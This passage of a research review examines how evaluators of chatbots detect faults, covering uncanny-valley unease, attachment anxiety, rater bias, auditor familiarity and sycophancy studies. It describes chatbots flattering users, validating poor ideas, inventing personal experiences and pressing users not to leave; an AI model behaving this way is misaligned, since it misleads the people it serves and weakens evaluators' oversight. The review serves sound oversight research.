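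Many chatbots have no face or body but can still seem to have a mind. In *Venturing into the uncanny valley of mind*, Stein and Ohler (2017) found that empathic characters in virtual reality seemed eerier to people who believed that autonomous AIs controlled them than to people who believed humans did, although the characters seemed equally humanlike and attractive in both cases. Jang, Lee and Song (2026), in *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?*, review related experiments in which a computer that could supposedly feel hunger and fear unnerved people more than one that could supposedly only plan and act. The usual explanation is that people consider feelings essential to humans and impossible for machines.

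Researchers disagree about how much an apparent mind matters. Jang and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which appearance often had a stronger effect on eeriness than a machine's supposed ability to feel. When people could see the machine as well as read about it, the description made almost no difference. However, the analysis suggested that an apparent mind still matters for AI without a body, which includes most chatbots.

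### Who feels it

In *Individual differences predict sensitivity to the uncanny valley*, MacDorman and Entezari (2015) gave American undergraduates questionnaires on nine traits and then showed them short videos of six figures: three androids (robots built to look human), a robot vacuum cleaner, a mechanical-looking humanoid and a racehorse trainer giving an interview. At least 489 students rated how eerie and how warm each figure seemed.

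The best predictor of finding the androids eerie was a three-item section of the Negative Attitudes toward Robots Scale (NARS) on emotions in dealing with robots. Its correlation with eeriness ratings was 0.41, so it accounted for about 17% of the variation between people. One of the items, scored in reverse, is "I would feel relaxed talking with robots", so the result is not very surprising, but a recruiter could still use it. Eeriness ratings also correlated with discomfort with reminders of death and the body (0.34) and with a belief that humans are fundamentally different from robots (0.28). General anxiety was a weak predictor (0.18).

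None of the nine traits predicted how eerie students found the racehorse trainer, so people who were sensitive to androids were not just giving high ratings to everything. One android's lip movements did not match its voice, and another's hand wobbled. MacDorman and Entezari suggested that perfectionists might detect more such defects, but they asked students only for their impressions, not for a list of what was wrong. Their measure of perfectionism, worry about making mistakes, correlated at just 0.13 with eeriness.

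Other research is less consistent. Strait and colleagues tested 48 correlations between NARS scores and aversion to robots and found none significant, although 72 participants would usually be enough to detect a correlation of 0.41. This may be because they used still photographs, while two of the androids in the videos spoke or protested about being in pain, which is closer to what the emotional items cover. In *A challenge to the study of individual differences in uncanny valley sensitivity*, Burleigh (2015) objected that group-level results like those of MacDorman and Entezari may hide large differences in how individuals respond.

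Diel and Lewis (2024), in *Domain-general and -specific individual difference predictors of an uncanny valley*, found that people who fear clowns also find androids and distorted faces more uncanny. Broader personality traits may matter less. *Mind reading machines* compared reactions to different kinds of robots that can detect what is in a person's mind, in two experiments with 335 and 536 people. Of six personality dimensions, only conscientiousness changed the result.

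A recruiter looking for uneasy evaluators should therefore ask about humanlike machines directly rather than use a general personality test. Even the NARS items may not apply to text, so a safer method would be to show applicants a few chatbot conversations and ask how uncomfortable each one makes them.

### Faults that feel pleasant

People may enjoy some of a chatbot's faults, such as praising a poor idea, claiming to have been through the same heartbreak as the user, or pleading with them to stay a little longer. An evaluator who likes this treatment has little reason to report it, but one who finds it creepy does. If unease works this way, uneasy evaluators would not need to be better at checking in general. They would be more sensitive to one class of faults, or would improve a panel's coverage by reporting problems that others experience as good service.

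One part of this argument has reasonable support. Developers often train chatbots by having people score sample responses, then adjusting the model toward those that score well. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, argue that chatbots trained this way may learn to validate users' beliefs because validation feels good to the people scoring them. If so, evaluators who are comfortable with humanlike systems help cause the problem, and a panel made up entirely of them would be poorly placed to notice it.

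The experiment by Jang and colleagues shows how easily people can accept a false claim of feeling. They had 193 Korean university students complete a scripted session with an AI counselor called Cure. In one version, Cure gave only objective information. In the second, it described a painful experience it had supposedly heard about from someone else. In the third, it described the experience as its own and said it had been left with negative feelings. Cure's picture was a photograph of a woman for half of the students and a faceless machine for the others.

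Students did not rate the third version as significantly more inappropriate than the others, even though Cure could not have had the experience. The questions covered whether Cure's statements were uncomfortable, awkward or clearly wrong. Across both pictures, students felt closer to Cure on average in the second and third versions than in the first. Closeness generally rose with the photograph as the disclosures became more personal, but with the machine picture it peaked at the secondhand story and then fell. Students who saw the machine picture may have felt some unease about the third version and expressed it through lower closeness ratings rather than complaints. A developer who asked testers only to report faults could miss such a reaction.

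Jang and colleagues did not measure how prone each student was to unease, so their results cannot show whether uneasy people would have objected. They also did not ask students to look for faults. The warm chatbot that Yazan and colleagues tested also swayed people who seldom mentioned its warmth.

The argument is weaker on whether seeing through a chatbot's humanlike manner protects people's judgment. Dohnány and colleagues suspect that people who become emotionally dependent on a chatbot struggle to notice when they should doubt it, but they say direct evidence is limited. In one study they cite, people's beliefs shifted more if they thought a chatbot was intelligent, and whether they thought it was conscious mattered less. An evaluator who finds a chatbot creepy but clever could therefore still believe what it says.

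### Anxious people as lookouts

Research on *attachment anxiety*, a fear of rejection and abandonment in close relationships, offers a rough parallel. Tsachi Ein-Dor and colleagues argue that this trait, usually considered a weakness, benefits groups. *Facing danger*, a review of their social defense theory, describes anxious people as staying alert to threats, reacting quickly to unclear signs of danger and warning others. The theory calls this *sentinel behavior*, and it is roughly what an employer would want from an evaluator.

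In the best-known experiment, researchers gradually filled a room with smoke. The people with the most attachment anxiety noticed it and alerted their group more readily than others. The experiment shows that anxious people give earlier warnings, but it doesn't show that their warnings are more reliable, because the smoke was real and every alarm was therefore correct.

Experiments on lying include both true and false statements, so they can in principle separate skill at spotting lies from a general tendency to suspect them. Lozano (2021), in *Anxious to Detect Deceit?*, describes two studies by Ein-Dor and Perry in which 202 and 58 people watched short videos and judged whether the speaker was honest. People with more attachment anxiety caught more of the lies, but their accuracy on true stories did not depend on their anxiety. Lozano finds this odd, since someone who can tell lies from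 truths should do better on both. But catching more lies without raising more false alarms, where a true story is judged a lie, can also reflect higher sensitivity. The bigger problem is that each study had only four true stories, so a rise in false alarms would have been hard to detect.

In *It takes an insecure liar to catch a liar*, Ein-Dor, Perry-Paldi and colleagues (2017) observed 68 people playing a card game in which players lie about their cards and accuse one another of lying. Anxious players scored higher on correct accusations minus false ones. Indiscriminate suspicion can also raise this score, because if players lie on more than half of their turns, extra random accusations will gain points on average.

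Lozano preregistered a direct test of the two explanations. On Mechanical Turk, 254 adults watched 20 one-minute videos, and in half of them the speaker was lying. For each additional standard deviation of attachment anxiety, the odds of calling a video a lie were 14% higher, whether or not the speaker was lying. People one standard deviation above the mean in anxiety mistook about 65% of the truthful videos for lies, compared with 59% for people one standard deviation below it. More anxious people were not significantly better at telling lies from truths.

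This evidence suggests that anxious people have a lower threshold rather than greater skill. But participants on average did no better than chance, so the test was too hard to measure differences in skill well. Lozano's estimates also don't rule out a gain in d′ of up to about 0.1 per standard deviation of anxiety, close to the small difference between the less and more favorable halves in the emissions study.

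The remaining results are mixed. Lozano cites an experiment in which 173 Chinese students listened to true and invented travel stories. Anxious students were less accurate when they could earn money for accuracy, and more inclined to believe the speaker when they could not. *Friend or foe?* (2017), however, reports that anxious people were better at distinguishing targets from non-targets in a realistic shooting task. Anxiety may help people notice visible threats without helping them judge whether someone is sincere. If so, it would be little help in spotting flattery in a chat.

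Attachment anxiety is also a different trait from unease around machines, and the two could have opposite effects on how people respond to chatbots. According to Dohnány and colleagues, people with insecure attachments may be particularly susceptible to companion-like chatbots because a chatbot carries no risk of rejection. A developer who recruited anxious people to spot problems might end up with the evaluators most likely to enjoy false intimacy.

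Anxious evaluators may also misremember what they saw. *Seeing you distorts my memory*, an article from Southern Methodist University, describes three studies in which people with high attachment anxiety were the most prone to false memories after watching a video of someone speaking. They remembered the same information more accurately when they read or heard it. Evaluators of video avatars should therefore probably mark problems as they occur instead of writing a report afterward.

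### Suspicion on a crisis line

The uneasy reaction closest to ordinary chatbot use may be suspecting that one is not talking to a person. *Are you an AI?* (Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) examined 75,777 WhatsApp conversations with a crisis helpline in India between May 2024 and March 2025. A search with a language model found 1,157 conversations, or 1.5%, in which the client suspected that the counselor was an AI. The monthly share rose from 0.8% in June 2024 to 2.6% in March 2025.

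All the counselors were human, so nearly all of these suspicions were wrong. Shah and colleagues allow that a few counselors may have secretly used AI, and that some clients may have been reacting to automated messages at the start of the chat. With no AI counselors in the study, the data include false alarms but can't show how often clients would correctly identify an AI, so a client who could spot one every time could look the same as one who was only guessing.

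However, the clients often had reason to complain. The most common trigger that the language model identified was a question the counselor had not directly answered (18%), followed by repetitive replies (15%), impersonal ones (12.5%) and slow ones (8.5%). Ignoring a question from someone in crisis is a fault whether a person or a machine does it. Although these clients were wrong about who was writing, they may have been right that the conversation was going badly. An uneasy evaluator who reports that a chatbot "feels off" could also be noticing a real fault, and the report becomes useful if the evaluator can point to the message that caused the feeling.

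All four triggers are signs of a cold or inattentive counselor. The hypothesis about unease concerns the opposite problem, a system that is too warm and personal. A chatbot that replies at once and remembers every detail would give these clients little reason for suspicion, even if it were flattering them. Shah and colleagues note that reviewers who do not know the source judge messages written with AI help to be more human and empathetic than messages written by people alone.

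The study did not compare these conversations with ones in which nobody became suspicious, and repetitive replies may be just as common in those. It also did not measure the clients' general attitudes. At least 250 of the suspicious clients said they did not want to talk to an AI, but most expressed no clear preference. Their suspicion may have depended more on the conversation than on their disposition.

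### Leaving before the fault appears

An evaluator who dislikes a conversation may end it early. Strait and colleagues let participants remove each photograph before its 12 seconds were up. Participants removed 38% of the photographs of nearly human figures, 30% of those of mechanical robots, and 37% of those of ordinary people. They said they were unnerved in 48% of the removals of nearly human figures, compared with 11% for mechanical robots. They removed the ordinary people mostly out of boredom, so an evaluator who is comfortable with a conversation may end it early too.

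People with attachment anxiety may be especially likely to leave a conversation early. Hirschberger, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2018), in *Effective Disengagement*, report that such people tended to stay away from threats and seek help. This may be sensible in an emergency, but an evaluator who leaves early will see only the start of a conversation. Dohnány and colleagues warn that conversations with chatbots can last for days and that new behavior can emerge in that time, which short tests are likely to miss. A chatbot's attempts to keep someone from leaving may also appear only after the person is attached to it. Uneasy evaluators might therefore be better at judging transcripts of long conversations than at having them.

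### An experiment to test unease

None of the experiments above counted the real chatbot faults that uneasy and comfortable evaluators found. A researcher who wanted to could measure evaluators' unease at least a week beforehand, using the emotional items from the NARS and reactions to sample conversations. Besides the usual matching of experience, pay and instructions, the two groups should have similar trust in AI's accuracy, or the experiment might only repeat the findings on skeptics.

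Both groups would then read the same transcripts and mark any message they considered a fault. Half of the transcripts would contain a planted error in how the chatbot treats the user, such as claiming to have lost a loved one, praising a dangerous plan or pressing the user to continue after they say goodbye. Half of the transcripts with an error and half of those without would use a warm tone, and the rest a plain one. The researcher would need to decide beforehand what counts as an error, for example whether a chatbot may say that it is "happy to help".

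The tone has to vary separately from the faults because a dislike of warmth could otherwise be mistaken for good judgment. The table shows, for each of three simple explanations, the transcripts in which uneasy evaluators would flag more problems than comfortable evaluators.

| Transcript | Lower threshold | Dislike of warmth | Better detection of these faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and faulty | More flags | More flags | More flags |
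| Warm and sound | More flags | More flags | No difference |
| Plain and faulty | More flags | No difference | More flags |
| Plain and sound | More flags | No difference | No difference |

An experiment that used only warm, faulty transcripts could not distinguish the explanations, because uneasy evaluators would look better under all of them. Some transcripts should also contain factual errors. If uneasy evaluators catch more false intimacy but no more factual errors, their advantage is specific to how a chatbot treats people. If they catch more of both, they may just be more careful readers.

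The experiment would need to be fairly large. Suppose each person reads 40 transcripts and measured d′ varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.65, partly through chance. About 75 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.3. Detecting a difference of 0.13, like the one in the emissions study, would take nearly 400 in each group.

In a second stage, evaluators would talk to the chatbot themselves. Some could stop whenever they liked, and others would have to continue for 30 exchanges. The researcher would program some faults to appear early and others only after the twentieth exchange. If uneasy evaluators found fewer late faults only when they were free to leave, requiring a minimum number of exchanges would solve the problem. The researcher could also group the evaluators' results into panels and check whether adding an uneasy evaluator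 uncovers more faults than adding another comfortable one.

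## Does liking a system, or growing used to it, make an evaluator less careful?

An uneasy evaluator may end a conversation too soon, while a comfortable one will probably stay longer but may be less inclined to look for faults. Comfort can come from liking the system, believing it is competent, becoming familiar with it or having ties to its makers. These often occur together, but they could weaken an evaluation in different ways. Someone who enjoys flattery may not see it as a fault, while someone who knows that a system is usually right may notice an odd answer and let it pass. An evaluator who depends on the developer for work may recognize a fault and not report it.

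### Flattery and ratings of quality

*Sycophancy* is agreeing with users too much or flattering them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how common it is in 11 language models and how people respond to it. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

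Two experiments, with 1,605 people in total, used four such disputes. Participants imagined being the author and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of their actions. Participants in all three experiments rated the approving replies higher in quality by 0.64, 0.90 and 0.46 points on a seven-point scale. They also trusted the source of these replies more and were more willing to consult it again.

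In the first two experiments, the approving reply was the faulty one, at least by the forum's standard. An evaluator who flagged the replies they rated lowest would tend to flag sound replies more often than flattering ones. Their d′ for this fault would be below zero, and changing their threshold would not correct that. The third experiment is harder to interpret because nobody established who was in the wrong, and a chatbot that always disapproves is also a poor adviser. The researchers did not include a neutral chatbot because they had found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

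Recruiting skeptics might not help much with this fault. Cheng and colleagues found no trait, including attitude toward AI, that significantly changed how much better participants rated the approving replies. In one experiment, though, approval made participants surer that they were in the right, and this effect was stronger in those with positive attitudes toward AI. In another, participants who were told that the reply came from an AI trusted it less and rated it lower than those told it came from a person, but it influenced their view of the dispute just as much.

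*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews similar findings about factual errors. In one experiment, a warning about AI as a source made people more skeptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims. In another, people were more satisfied with an AI search tool than with ordinary search even when it led them to less accurate decisions. A developer therefore can't use satisfaction scores to tell whether people checked an answer carefully.

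Cheng and colleagues did not ask participants to look for faults, and an evaluator whose checklist includes flattery might do better. Having people judge conversations in which they have no stake may also help. The forum's readers, who had nothing to gain from siding with the people who posted, were willing to tell them they were wrong.

### A polite chatbot that people checked more carefully

Tone has less consistent effects than agreement. In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave 196 students at a university and a military academy a difficult 30-question multiple-choice quiz. A simulated chatbot helped 120 of them, and it was right about 21 questions and wrong about 9. It wrote in a neutral tone to 68 of these students and added polite phrases such as "with respect" for the other 52.

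Students accepted fewer mistakes from a polite chatbot, though one might expect politeness to make them accept more. Using signal detection theory, Pak and colleagues found that these students were better at telling the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones and more cautious about accepting either. They call the effect modest, but it may have been larger than they report.

According to the paper, students accepted 64% of the neutral chatbot's right answers and 25% of its wrong ones, compared with 62% and 20% for the polite chatbot. At those rates, students with the polite chatbot could have scored at most about 67% on the quiz, but they averaged 69%. The figures make sense if they are shares of all 30 questions, so the table converts them on that assumption. It counts rejecting a wrong answer as a hit and rejecting a right answer as a false alarm.

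| Chatbot | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 17% | 9% | 0.40 | 1.17 |
| Polite | 33% | 11% | 0.77 | 0.82 |

On either reading, politeness was associated with more hits, slightly more false alarms and higher sensitivity. By the converted rates, students also accepted most of the wrong answers from both chatbots. This is less surprising given that students without a chatbot answered only 39% of the questions correctly.

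Students with the polite chatbot reported more mental effort (4.71 against 3.75 on average), so they may have read its answers more closely. Pak and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar tone might have caught their attention, in which case the benefit could fade as evaluators get used to it. The rewording may also have revealed some errors. In the paper's printed example, the neutral version states as fact that an invented architect designed Hearst Castle, whereas the polite version adds that his role "warrants polite further inquiry", which a reader could easily take as a sign of doubt.

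The experiment also provides little evidence about liking, because students did not trust the polite chatbot more or rate its answers more highly. The warm chatbot that Yazan and colleagues tested did make people accept more wrong answers. Cheng and colleagues varied tone separately from agreement, and found that a friendly tone made no significant difference to how people judged the disputes. A pleasant manner doesn't always make people less careful, and being told they are right seems to be the greater danger.

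### Warm models make more mistakes

Making a chatbot warmer can also make it wrong more often. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, trained five models on replies they had rewritten in a warmer style without changing the content. They then tested the models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm versions' error rates were about 7.4 percentage points higher on average than the originals'. The researchers also trained two of the models toward a colder style instead, and these did about as well as the originals or better.

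This finding concerns the system's output, not how carefully people check it. Confusing the two could make careless evaluators look good. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers in 1,000 and its warm version gives 174. An evaluator who catches 60% of the original's errors finds 60. If warmth makes the evaluator less careful and they catch only 50% of the warm version's errors, they still find 87. To measure how warmth affects evaluators, a researcher has to keep the errors the same and change only the tone.

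### Knowing that a system is usually right

An evaluator may not like a system and still defer to it because it seems to know more than they do. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied this with 106 British freelancers, who each judged 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and a language model had chosen the right one for 75% of the questions. The researchers told participants that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

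Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They then read the model's answer and explanation, revised their estimates, spent about 20 minutes researching the question online and gave a final estimate. Half of them also received a list of questions the model had written to help them check its claims.

After the research, participants were on average more confident in the model's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Their final judgments were right 74% of the time without the list and 73% with it, and they would have done slightly better by accepting every answer from the model. For every wrong answer they corrected, they must also have rejected about one right answer. The research was of some use, because participants moved less toward the model's wrong answers than toward its right ones, but it did not make them good at catching errors.

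Many participants grew more confident because they found nothing that contradicted the model. That is reasonable if the search would probably have exposed a mistake, but often it would not have. Experts judged that when the model was wrong, only 39% of its suggested questions were likely to point a layperson toward the right answer. One participant who could not settle a legal question sided with the model because "more often than not, AI is correct".

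Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that supports what one already believes. But they told every participant the same thing about the model's accuracy, so we can't tell from the experiment how much that belief contributed. Participants who thought the model was right half the time might also have struggled to find evidence against it. In a survey of knowledge workers cited by Blanchard and colleagues, people with more confidence in generative AI reported less critical thinking, while people with more confidence in their own ability reported more. This fits the idea that belief in competence matters, though the survey relies on people's own accounts of their thinking.

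An extended version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), points out that even highly trained judges may assume a model is competent, since otherwise nobody would be paying them to evaluate it. It also reports a partial remedy from an earlier experiment with 192 people. When the model had argued for both possible answers before the conversation began, participants were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, but no more accurate overall than the model alone.

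### When errors are rare

A system that is nearly always right poses a further problem, because an evaluator may see hundreds of good outputs before a bad one. Pak and colleagues cite a 2014 meta-analysis of automation by Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, which describes a *lumberjack effect* (the taller the tree, the harder it falls). More advanced and reliable automation helps people more while it works, but they also depend on it more, so they do worse when it fails.

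Evaluators could miss rare errors even if their attention never lapsed, because the best threshold depends on how common errors are. If p is the share of flawed outputs and a miss is exactly as bad as a false alarm, an evaluator makes the fewest mistakes by setting the threshold at:

c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

The table applies this to the comfortable evaluator from the earlier example, whose d′ was 1.90.

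| Share of outputs that are flawed | Best c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 83% | 17% |
| 10% | 1.16 | 42% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 2.42 | 7% | 0.04% |

When 1% of outputs are flawed, an evaluator who only wants to be right as often as possible will miss 93% of the flaws, because their threshold for reporting a flaw rises while their sensitivity stays the same. Most developers would not want this, because missing a flaw is usually worse than raising a false alarm. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold returns to 0 and the hit rate to 83%. A developer could recover many of the missed flaws by rewarding hits much more than it penalizes false alarms.

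Lapses of attention are a different problem from a higher threshold for flagging. An evaluator who has stopped reading closely has lower sensitivity, and rewarding flags will not restore it. A developer could tell the two problems apart by planting errors in long runs of mostly sound output and checking whether the threshold (c) rises or sensitivity (d′) falls.

None of the experiments on AI output described so far shows how quickly attention slips when errors are rare. Wrong answers made up 30% of the total in the politeness experiment and 25% in the one by Recchia and colleagues. Beck and colleagues varied how reliable the AI seemed at first, but only over three figures, a very short run compared with a day of testing.

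### Returning auditors and who pays them

Factory audits offer better evidence about familiarity and financial ties. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analyzed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories, conducted in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The auditors all worked for one company, which checked whether suppliers followed codes of conduct covering issues such as child labor, working hours and fire safety. Auditors reported fewer violations when at least one member of the team had audited the factory before, and when the supplier or its agent paid for the audit rather than the buyer.

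The analysis compared audits of the same factory and adjusted for the number of previous audits, whether the visit was a narrower follow-up, and whether the factory knew about it in advance. These steps make it less likely that returning auditors reported fewer violations just because factories improved over time.

Short and colleagues suggest two ways familiarity could have this effect. Returning auditors may concentrate on the areas where they found problems last time and overlook new problems. They may also become friendly with the managers and give them the benefit of the doubt, or even take bribes, and so not report violations they see. Because the data contain only reported violations, they can't show which explanation is right, or rule out that returning auditors knew the factory better and raised fewer false alarms.

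Experience in the job seems to have the opposite effect from familiarity with a particular factory. Teams with longer-serving auditors reported more violations, though each extra year added less than the one before. Among teams whose members were all 30 or younger, the published coefficients imply about 5% more violations when the longest-serving member was in their second year rather than their first. Teams with more training in auditing skills also reported more violations. This resembles the earlier finding that frequent ChatGPT users were very good at recognizing AI-written text. Evaluators can learn a lot from testing many systems without becoming attached to any of them.

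All-male teams reported fewer violations than other teams. This may be because men and women search for problems or apply rules differently, but auditors told the researchers that most factory workers were women, who spoke more openly to female auditors. If that explains the result, the difference came from access to witnesses, and there is little reason to expect the same pattern among people who test a chatbot by typing to it.

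The results on repeat visits probably apply in part to AI testing. People who have tested earlier versions of a system may go back to the weaknesses they already know, as returning auditors may have done. Evaluators could also befriend the developer's staff, as auditors could befriend managers, since these staff brief them, hear their complaints and decide whether to hire them again.

The result on payment is harder to apply. A developer that hires outside testers resembles a supplier paying for its own audit, and the testers may fear losing the next contract if they report too many faults. But a supplier usually wants to pass the audit, while a developer testing a system before release may want to hear about its faults. Testers are probably more likely to be lenient when the developer plans to publish the results or show them to a regulator.

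A developer could check for both effects by giving new and returning evaluators the same system with the same deliberately planted errors. If returning evaluators missed more of the errors, familiarity would be making them notice less. If they recorded the errors in private notes but left them out of their reports to the developer, the problem would be their ties to the developer.

### Rapport over many sessions

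No one has shown that building rapport with an AI system over many sessions makes trained evaluators find fewer problems. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues had at most one conversation, with eight rounds. The freelancers in the study by Recchia and colleagues took part for weeks, but they read prepared answers, so they could not form a relationship with the model. The factory auditors were professionals who returned to the same places, but any rapport they had was with people. Blanchard and colleagues note that researchers have done little work on stable individual differences in how people scrutinize AI output.

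A researcher could test this directly by randomly assigning trained evaluators to hold, say, 20 sessions with either one chatbot that remembers them or a series of unfamiliar ones. Both groups would then check the same transcripts, seeded with errors. The researcher would tell the first group that the transcripts came from their usual chatbot and the second group that they came from a new one. A lower d′ in the first group would suggest that they were worse at detecting errors. A higher threshold for reporting errors, with no difference in d′, would suggest that they were reluctant to criticize a familiar system.

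### What a friendly conversation can reach

Developers might still want some friendly evaluators, because a long, friendly conversation can expose faults that a hostile one misses. The experiments on warm models support part of this argument. Ibrahim and colleagues added short personal statements to their test questions. Without these statements, the warm models' error rate was 6.8 percentage points higher than that of the original models. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, but did not change significantly when the user expressed anger. A tester who only attacks a warm chatbot could therefore underestimate how often it misleads people who confide in it.

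But these faults appeared without any real rapport. The researchers only added a sentence or two to each question, which a skeptic could also do. A skeptic could also easily provoke sycophancy about personal disputes by pasting in a description of one. A friendly evaluator would have an advantage only in finding faults that appear after a long and sincere exchange that a skeptic could not convincingly imitate. Such faults may exist, but these experiments don't show that they do.

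A longer conversation does not necessarily make an evaluator better at judging what the system says. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people used a chatbot to answer difficult questions. On factual questions, each additional message a participant sent was associated with about 7% lower odds of a correct final answer. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, so the extra messages did not necessarily cause the lower accuracy. On questions about long stories, conversation length made no significant difference.

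A developer can divide the work to get some of the benefits of friendliness without relying on a friendly evaluator's judgment. One person would talk to the system for as long as they liked, confide in it and let it flatter them. Someone else, who had never spoken to it and did not know which answers the first person had enjoyed, would then read the transcript and mark the faults.

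## How much of the disagreement between raters comes from their attitudes?

Two people who read the same transcript may mark different messages as faults, even if neither has ever spoken to the chatbot. When the task has a known right answer, as with the emissions figures, researchers can tell who was mistaken. They often can't when raters judge whether a joke is offensive or a reply is harmful, and these ratings vary a great deal. Attitudes explain some of the variation. For example, people's beliefs about racism can predict what they flag much better than their race or gender does. But most of the difference between raters remains unexplained, and the main studies concern beliefs about speech, race and morality rather than trust in AI.

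### Dividing up the variation

Some disagreement comes from the task. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes ambiguity, where the rater lacks context, from vagueness, where the instructions don't fully define what to look for. A rater may not know whether an insult was a joke between friends, or whether "toxic" includes swearing. Raters also have different values, and sometimes they misread an item or click the wrong button.

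To measure how much each source contributes, researchers collect several ratings of each item and fit a statistical model. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, start from a simple one:

rating = overall average + rater effect + item effect + remainder

The rater effect is how much harsher or milder a person is than the average rater, and the item effect is how bad raters generally find the item. To find out how much group membership matters, the researchers add the rater's age, gender, ethnicity or culture to the model and measure how much the variance of the rater effects shrinks. If it shrinks by 5%, group membership explains 5% of the overall differences in harshness between raters.

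A rater effect resembles the threshold in signal detection theory, since a harsh rater flags more of everything. If an attitude makes someone object to only one kind of content, its effect mostly ends up in the remaining variance, mixed with slips. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) use Daniel Kahneman's terms for these differences in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. *Level noise* is a person's general harshness, *pattern noise* is how they react to particular cases, and *occasion noise* is how much their judgment of the same case varies over time. To separate pattern noise from occasion noise, a researcher can have people rate the same items twice or check whether they react the same way to similar items.

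### How a majority label hides a minority

Suppose ten raters, A to J, judge a chatbot's replies, 12 of which mock a religion. Raters A, B and C flag all 12, and the other seven flag none, so a majority vote would label all 12 safe. Suppose instead that each rater flags 30% of these replies at random. A majority vote would again label nearly all of them safe. The table shows who might flag the first four replies in each case.

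| Reply | Flagged by a consistent minority | Flagged at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | B, F, H |
| 2 | A, B, C | A, D, J |
| 3 | A, B, C | C, F, G |
| 4 | A, B, C | D, E, I |

Each reply gets three flags whether raters A, B and C flag every reply or a random three of the ten raters flag each one, so a developer who keeps only the totals cannot tell these cases apart. Recording who flagged each reply makes it easy to tell, because the chance that a random three would be A, B and C is 1 in 120 for each reply.

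Small panels make the minority view harder to see. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, note that most annotation tasks use only three to five raters per conversation. If a random three of these ten raters judged each reply, at least two of the three would call a mocking reply unsafe 18% of the time, and those verdicts would look like occasional errors.

The statistical model can also hide the minority. If each of the other seven raters objects just as often to some other kind of reply, all ten flag the same share of replies. Their rater effects are then zero, and the model counts their consistent objections as part of the remainder.

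### Beliefs about racism and harm

The clearest evidence that attitudes matter comes from research on offensive language. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Americans rate how offensive and how racist 15 social media posts were. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in African American English, and five contained swearing. Participants then filled in questionnaires on seven attitudes. The table shows how some of their characteristics correlated with rating the anti-Black posts as racist. The figure for gender was converted from another measure of effect size.

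| Characteristic of the rater | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 |
| Belief that hate speech is harmful | 0.53 |
| Support for free offensive speech | −0.47 |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 |
| Empathy | 0.29 |
| Being a woman | about 0.17 |
| Being Black rather than white | not significant |

Racist beliefs account for about 33% of the variation in participants' average ratings of these posts, and gender for about 3%. The 33% would probably be lower for single ratings, because averaging five posts cancels out some chance error. The questionnaire also overlaps with the task, because it measured denial of racial inequality and one of the posts played down anti-Black racism. Agreeing with the questionnaire is nearly the same opinion as not finding that post racist.

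People with more racist beliefs rated posts in African American English as slightly more racist than other participants did (a correlation of 0.09). In a second study, with 173 raters and 571 posts, raters with more racist beliefs again tended to give anti-Black posts lower ratings. Conservative raters found posts in African American English more offensive and more racist. An attitude can therefore make someone flag fewer posts of one kind and more of another, so a single measure of strictness would not capture its effect.

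Moral values have weaker effects. In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) had 4,309 people in 21 countries rate how offensive online comments were on a five-point scale, then complete a questionnaire on six moral values. Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variance in ratings, compared with 2.9% for country and 0.7% for region. People rated comments 0.14 points more offensive for each point they scored above their country's average on Care (concern about harm to others), and 0.05 points more offensive for each point above it on Purity (concern about contamination and degradation).

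Values explain only part of the 39.5%. The ratings had a standard deviation of roughly 1.3 points, so the variance between individuals was about 0.7. Even if Care scores had a standard deviation of a full point, which is probably an overestimate because most people score high, a coefficient of 0.14 would explain a variance of only about 0.02, or 3% of the differences between individuals. The rest could come from other attitudes, from how people use a five-point scale, or from how carefully they read.

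A later analysis of the same participants, *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), grouped them by region and then by similarity of moral values. For each group, it divided members' agreement with one another by their agreement with outsiders, so a ratio above 1 means that members agreed more with one another. Six of the eight regions had ratios significantly above 1, but only one of the six moral groups did. Another moral group had a ratio of 0.75, so its members agreed more with outsiders than with one another.

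Region therefore did better than moral values in this comparison, although a person's own Care score had predicted their ratings in the earlier one. This may be partly because the moral values grouping combines six values that can have different effects. Agreement was also low in every group, with the highest reliability only 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

### What demographics explain

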